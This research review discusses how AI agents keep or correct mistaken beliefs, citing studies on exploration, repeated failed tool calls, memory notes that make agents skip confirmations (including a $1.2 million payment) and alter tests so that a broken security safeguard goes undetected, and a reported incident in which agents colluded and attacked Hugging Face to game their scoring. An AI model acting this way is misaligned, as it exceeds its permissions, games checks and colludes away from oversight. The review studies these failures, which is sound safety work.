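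This looks very much like incomplete learning. The model starts with a false belief about the other options, gets a reward that seems acceptable and never learns that it could have had three times as much. A Bayes-optimal agent could do the same, but only if it trusted the labels almost completely. With nine turns left, it would lose at most 25 points by trying another option (assuming rewards can't be negative) and might gain 50 points a turn. If no other gain is possible, the test is worthwhile whenever the chance of that gain is above about 5 per cent.

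The models also explored far more and relied less on the labels when Austin and colleagues used negative average rewards (−25, −50 and −75). The gaps between the options were the same as before, so testing them was just as worthwhile. Austin and colleagues suggest that the models had learned from their training text what a normal reward looks like, and so treated a positive reward as good enough but tried other options after a negative one.

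These results support the view that incomplete learning is dangerous, because agents kept a false belief from training data even though they could easily have corrected it. However, each condition had only ten runs, the models were fairly small, and Gemini was much harder to mislead than the other two.

### Failing to explore and deciding not to

An agent that never tries an option may have judged it not worth testing, or it may have failed to think of a test or to carry one out. Researchers can sometimes tell which by changing what the agent knows or what help it has. *Explore or Confirm?* (Karim and Keon, 2026) does this with a simulated laboratory. The agent searches 160,000 imaginary proteins for a good one and has 60 measurements, in 15 rounds of four. It can use each measurement on a new candidate or on one it has already ordered. Readings are noisy, so repeating one helps to separate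 a good candidate from a lucky result, but it uses up a chance to find something better. Only 7 per cent of candidates work at all. If the agent orders one that doesn't, the laboratory rejects the order and the agent picks a replacement. It loses the measurement only if three replacements in a row also fail.

The table compares five models to a simple scripted rule that tries small changes to its best candidate so far. "Grid" is an artificial set of proteins, and GB1 is a real set with disguised names. The best possible score in both is 8.762.

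| Agent | Repeat orders, grid | Final pick, grid | Repeat orders, GB1 | Final pick, GB1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 75% | 7.62 | 63% | 4.78 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 7.70 | 92% | 1.12 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 91% | 7.76 | 96% | 0.84 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 44% | 7.67 | 19% | 6.36 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 7.69 | 11% | 4.90 |
| Scripted rule | 24% | 7.87 | 1% | 6.09 |

Opus 4.7, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 spent most of their measurements on candidates they had already ordered. On GB1, DeepSeek tested an average of 2.4 different candidates per campaign. Caution about noise alone does not explain this, because when Karim and Keon removed the noise on the grid, half to nearly all of the three models' orders were still repeats. Without noise, repeating a successful measurement gives the agent no new information. About 15 per cent of orders for working candidates fail at random and may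 be worth repeating, but these failures explain only a small part of the total.

Karim and Keon then tried three kinds of help. Neither a running summary of past readings nor a description of how the proteins' scores worked changed the share of repeat orders by more than five percentage points. A list of untried candidates reduced repeat orders in all three models, and on GB1 it closed most of the gap between the scripted rule and the two weakest models. The models had apparently run out of new candidates to suggest. That is a failure to explore, because an agent that had decided new candidates weren't worth testing would have had little use for the list.

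Gemini 3.1 Pro had the opposite problem. On the grid, it usually chose its winner after a single measurement, so a lucky result could leave it with a false hope, which a second measurement might have corrected. GPT-6.1 Sol did best of the five models on both real proteins tested, though its lead over the scripted rule on GB1 is uncertain. All five worked without tools, which a laboratory would probably provide.

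An agent's written reasoning sometimes favours exploring when its actions don't. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) used a second language model to rate how strongly each agent's reasoning favoured exploring, then compared the ratings with what the agent tried next. For reasoning models, the ratings did not correlate with how rare or new the chosen experiments were. The correlations became positive when the agents had a tool that estimated uncertainty, so the agents evidently needed help finding experiments that would explore.

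Agents have a similar problem on longer projects. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) gave agents research questions and hundreds of hours of computing time. In pilot runs the agents committed to an approach too quickly, so the researchers told them to spend a minimum amount of time exploring. The agents still committed too quickly to unpromising approaches and didn't substantively answer the questions.

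One remedy is to build a known exploration method into the agent. *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026) describes work by Arumugam and Griffiths (2025), who had a language model carry out the steps of a form of Thompson sampling. This worked much better than relying on a prompt to produce exploration.

None of these experiments included a dangerous option, so they can't show whether the agents would have avoided one. They do weaken the safety argument for present agents in one respect, because that argument relies on an agent running tests that risk little and refusing ruinous ones, and these agents neglected tests that would have lost them almost nothing. A model that explores little because it has run out of ideas might start exploring as soon as someone gives it a list of things to try, even if some are unsafe.

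### Repeating a call that has just failed

A learner with the hot stove effect avoids whatever went badly. Small language models can do the opposite, as Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, found with six models of 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. Agents act by writing calls, which are short commands to other programs, such as a request to look up a contact. When a call fails, the harness normally adds both the call and the error message to the transcript, so that the model can correct itself. Gumaan measured whether this works:

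corrective gain = log(probability of writing the failed call before the attempt) − log(probability of writing it after the failure)

The gain should be positive, but it was negative for all six models. Among four possible calls, the average probability of the failed one rose from 0.06 to 0.54 after the failure. It rose from 0.14 to 0.88 in the smallest model, but only from 0.01 to 0.25 in Llama-3.2-1B. When Gumaan had the models always write the most probable token, they wrote the exact call that failed in 19 per cent of cases after the failure and in none before it.

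Gumaan then replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement, to separate the effect of the call's text from the effect of the reported failure. The text alone accounted for 83 per cent of the change. Language models tend to copy text already in their context, and here copying outweighed any effect of the error message. In a second test, with faulty computer programs, the error messages made the models slightly less likely to repeat the faulty code, but the tendency to copy was far stronger.

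Telling the model not to repeat a failed call didn't help. Deleting the failed attempt from the transcript made exact repeats 2.6 times as common, because the model then had the same context that had led to the mistake. Replacing the call with a short description of what went wrong removed 76 per cent of the effect.

The model need not believe that the call will work next time, so this shouldn't be called false hope. Both readings of incomplete learning assume that a bad result makes an agent less willing to try the same thing again, so the finding supports neither. It does show that designers can't take that assumption for granted. The finding may not apply to today's most capable models, because the effect was weaker in the larger model within each family. Gumaan warns against using these six models to guess the size at which the effect would disappear. The failures were also harmless,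 so the experiment provides little evidence about how an agent would respond to a serious accident.

### When permission to skip a check spreads

Larger models can learn too much from a single experience. Many agents now keep notes between sessions, and *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fisac and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when those notes come from harmless conversations. An agent received a minor programming chore, such as deleting an outdated to-do file. When it asked for confirmation, the user said it need not keep asking. The agent finished the job and wrote a note for future sessions.

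In a new session, the agent faced a simulated task with much higher stakes, such as a $1.2 million payment run that included an unverified account. It could ask the user or inspect the details before acting, and its instructions were to be careful with irreversible actions. The table shows how often agents acted without the necessary check in 100 scenarios from everyday life.

| Model | No memory | Transcript of the chore | Agent's own note |
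|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0.4% | 34% | 79% |
| Opus 4.7 | 0.6% | 23% | 58% |
| Sonnet 5 | 11% | 14% | 39% |
| Opus 4.8 | 1% | 17% | 16% |
| Fable 5 | 1% | 3% | 5% |

These five models turned the user's remark into a standing rule, such as never asking before deleting something, in between 69 and 94 per cent of their notes. But writing a narrower note was not enough to prevent agents from skipping checks. They also skipped checks after reading the plain transcript, which recorded exactly what the user had allowed. They even skipped optional checks that they could run themselves without disturbing anyone.

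This partly resembles the hot stove effect. After a mild rebuke for asking a question, the agent stopped asking, so it couldn't learn that the user would have welcomed a question about the payment. But a calculating agent would take the stakes into account. If an unnecessary question annoys the user as much as losing $10, and the whole payment has a 1 in 1,000 chance of going to the wrong place, the expected loss from not asking is $1,200. The same question about an old to-do file isn't worth the annoyance. The agents that skipped both checks seem to have applied a rule without weighing what was at risk.

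A related experiment shows how such a habit can hide the evidence against it. Programmers write small tests that fail when a program misbehaves. Liang and colleagues had agents repair tests that were out of date, then gave them correct tests that were failing because a safeguard was broken. In one case, the broken safeguard gave administrator rights to unknown users. In 33 of 60 attempts, agents with notes from the earlier repairs altered the test so that it no longer caught the fault. Agents without notes did this in none of 15 attempts. Once the test passes, nothing in the agent's work suggests a mistake.

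Notes could also make agents too critical. When a user complained that uncritical feedback had let errors through, Opus 4.7 wrote notes that led it to find fault with about 60 per cent of sound arguments, up from about 1 per cent. Memory could therefore make an agent less cautious than it should be, or too suspicious, depending on what it had concluded about the user.

The experiments support the view that incomplete learning makes agents more dangerous more clearly than the bandit studies do, because the agents acted on mistaken beliefs about what people wanted and skipped the step that would have corrected those beliefs. But the scenarios were simulations designed to bring out harmful behaviour, and they mostly involved Anthropic models. Liang and colleagues also tested each note in separate, short tasks, so they didn't show how long the habit would last if users began to object.

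It is also unclear whether the problem shrinks as models improve. Fable 5, the strongest of the five Claude models, was barely affected. But on another benchmark, which an agent can pass only by cheating, notes from ordinary test repairs raised Opus 4.8's rate of cheating from 29 to 74 per cent, a much larger increase than in the older Opus 4.7.

### Beliefs learned from someone else's reactions

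Training can also give a language model beliefs that don't come from its own experience. The synthetic documents in the section on planted beliefs stated false facts about the world. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) instead trained models on how a person with a certain belief might react to everyday events such as a late bus. Each training set had about 343 short replies, all based on one of six beliefs about oneself: being worthless, unlovable or incapable, or the opposite of one of these. The replies almost never named the belief.

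Wu and colleagues then gave ten models a questionnaire about other kinds of thought, such as how they would cope with a problem or explain why something had happened. The models chose the answer that matched their trained belief 14 to 24 percentage points more often than before.

The belief also affected unrelated tasks. Models trained to react as someone incapable were more likely to answer "I don't know" to factual questions, even when they knew the answer. On questions that both versions answered correctly when they had to choose an answer, the "incapable" version said it didn't know 2.7 to 5.6 times as often as the "capable" one. It was also 9 to 14 percentage points more likely to give up after being told that an answer was wrong. Such an agent wrongly fears that it is incompetent, and giving up deprives it of the successes that might correct that fear.

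Models trained to react as if they were unlovable predicted worse treatment from other people, which more closely resembles the accounting agent that hides its mistakes. But this effect was only slightly larger than the effect of the other negative beliefs, so it is weak evidence that training on reactions can produce a specific fear of people.

In these tests, the false beliefs made models less useful but no more likely to comply with harmful requests, which they refused 94 to 100 per cent of the time in all conditions. At least for a model that answers questions, this fits the safety reading's claim that false fears are an acceptable loss. Wu and colleagues used "belief" only for a pattern of responses, and they didn't test whether contrary evidence or a long conversation would change it. Their results show that training can create such a pattern, but not that it would last, as a planted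 fear would need to.

### Agents that investigated their own scoring

The clearest recent case of agents testing something on a large scale was in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was testing the agents on cybersecurity problems, some of which were impossible to solve. Wijk and Cotra of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days on site studying the agents' behaviour for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

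About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another communicated through an unauthorised message board. In a short summary, Greenblatt (2026) writes that the agents found a general way to cheat within four hours, then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept it. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, the investigators concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face to understand how the scoring program worked. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) similarly describes the attack as part of the agents' research into exploiting the scoring system.

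Cohen, Hutter and Osborne's argument about reward predicts this kind of behaviour. The agents didn't know exactly what their score depended on, and they went to great lengths to find out. The incident is strong evidence against relying on incomplete learning to keep capable agents away from their own evaluation.

The test's scoring may help explain why the agents weren't deterred. Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face*, citing an article in Fortune, reports that Brad Knox, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, and two co-authors examined the scoring. An agent that couldn't solve a problem received the same failing score whether it admitted this or the evaluators caught it cheating. If a successful cheat scores 1 and everything else scores 0, even a 1 per cent chance of success makes cheating the better choice for an agent that cares only about its score.

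The agents also seem to have accepted losses for one another's benefit. According to Mother Jones, one agent wrote that it should obey the collective, tried to delay, and then apparently agreed to an experiment that would make it fail its own task. By the calculation in the previous section, copies that share their results and care about their total reward should accept far more risk to one copy than a single agent would accept to itself. The incident doesn't show that the agents reasoned this way, but isolating each agent would have removed the opportunity to accept losses for the others.

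The evidence about the agents' motives is limited. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that OpenAI set the terms of the investigation and confined it to one week of a roughly two-month episode. To read the records, the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, an AI model that had taken part in the hacking. They were not confident they would have noticed if it had lied to them. Wijk called the AI analysis "very credulous" because the agents' reasoning often swayed it.

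Later accounts describe the motive differently. In September, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* attributed the intrusion to models "resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks". Financiarul reports that the agents wanted to hide their cheating. Both accounts are compatible with the agents being interested in the scoring program, since agents that want to pass off a cheat as a solution need to know how the program would detect it.

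None of the accounts establishes whether the agents calculated that the attack was worthwhile or repeated a habit from training. According to Financiarul, Anthropic separately rewarded a model repeatedly for taking shortcuts in its tasks. The model then became more likely to break rules in new simulations, and in one cybersecurity exercise it attacked systems outside its assignment to get the right answers. An agent with this kind of habit might keep looking for shortcuts even when the expected penalty for getting caught outweighed the gain.
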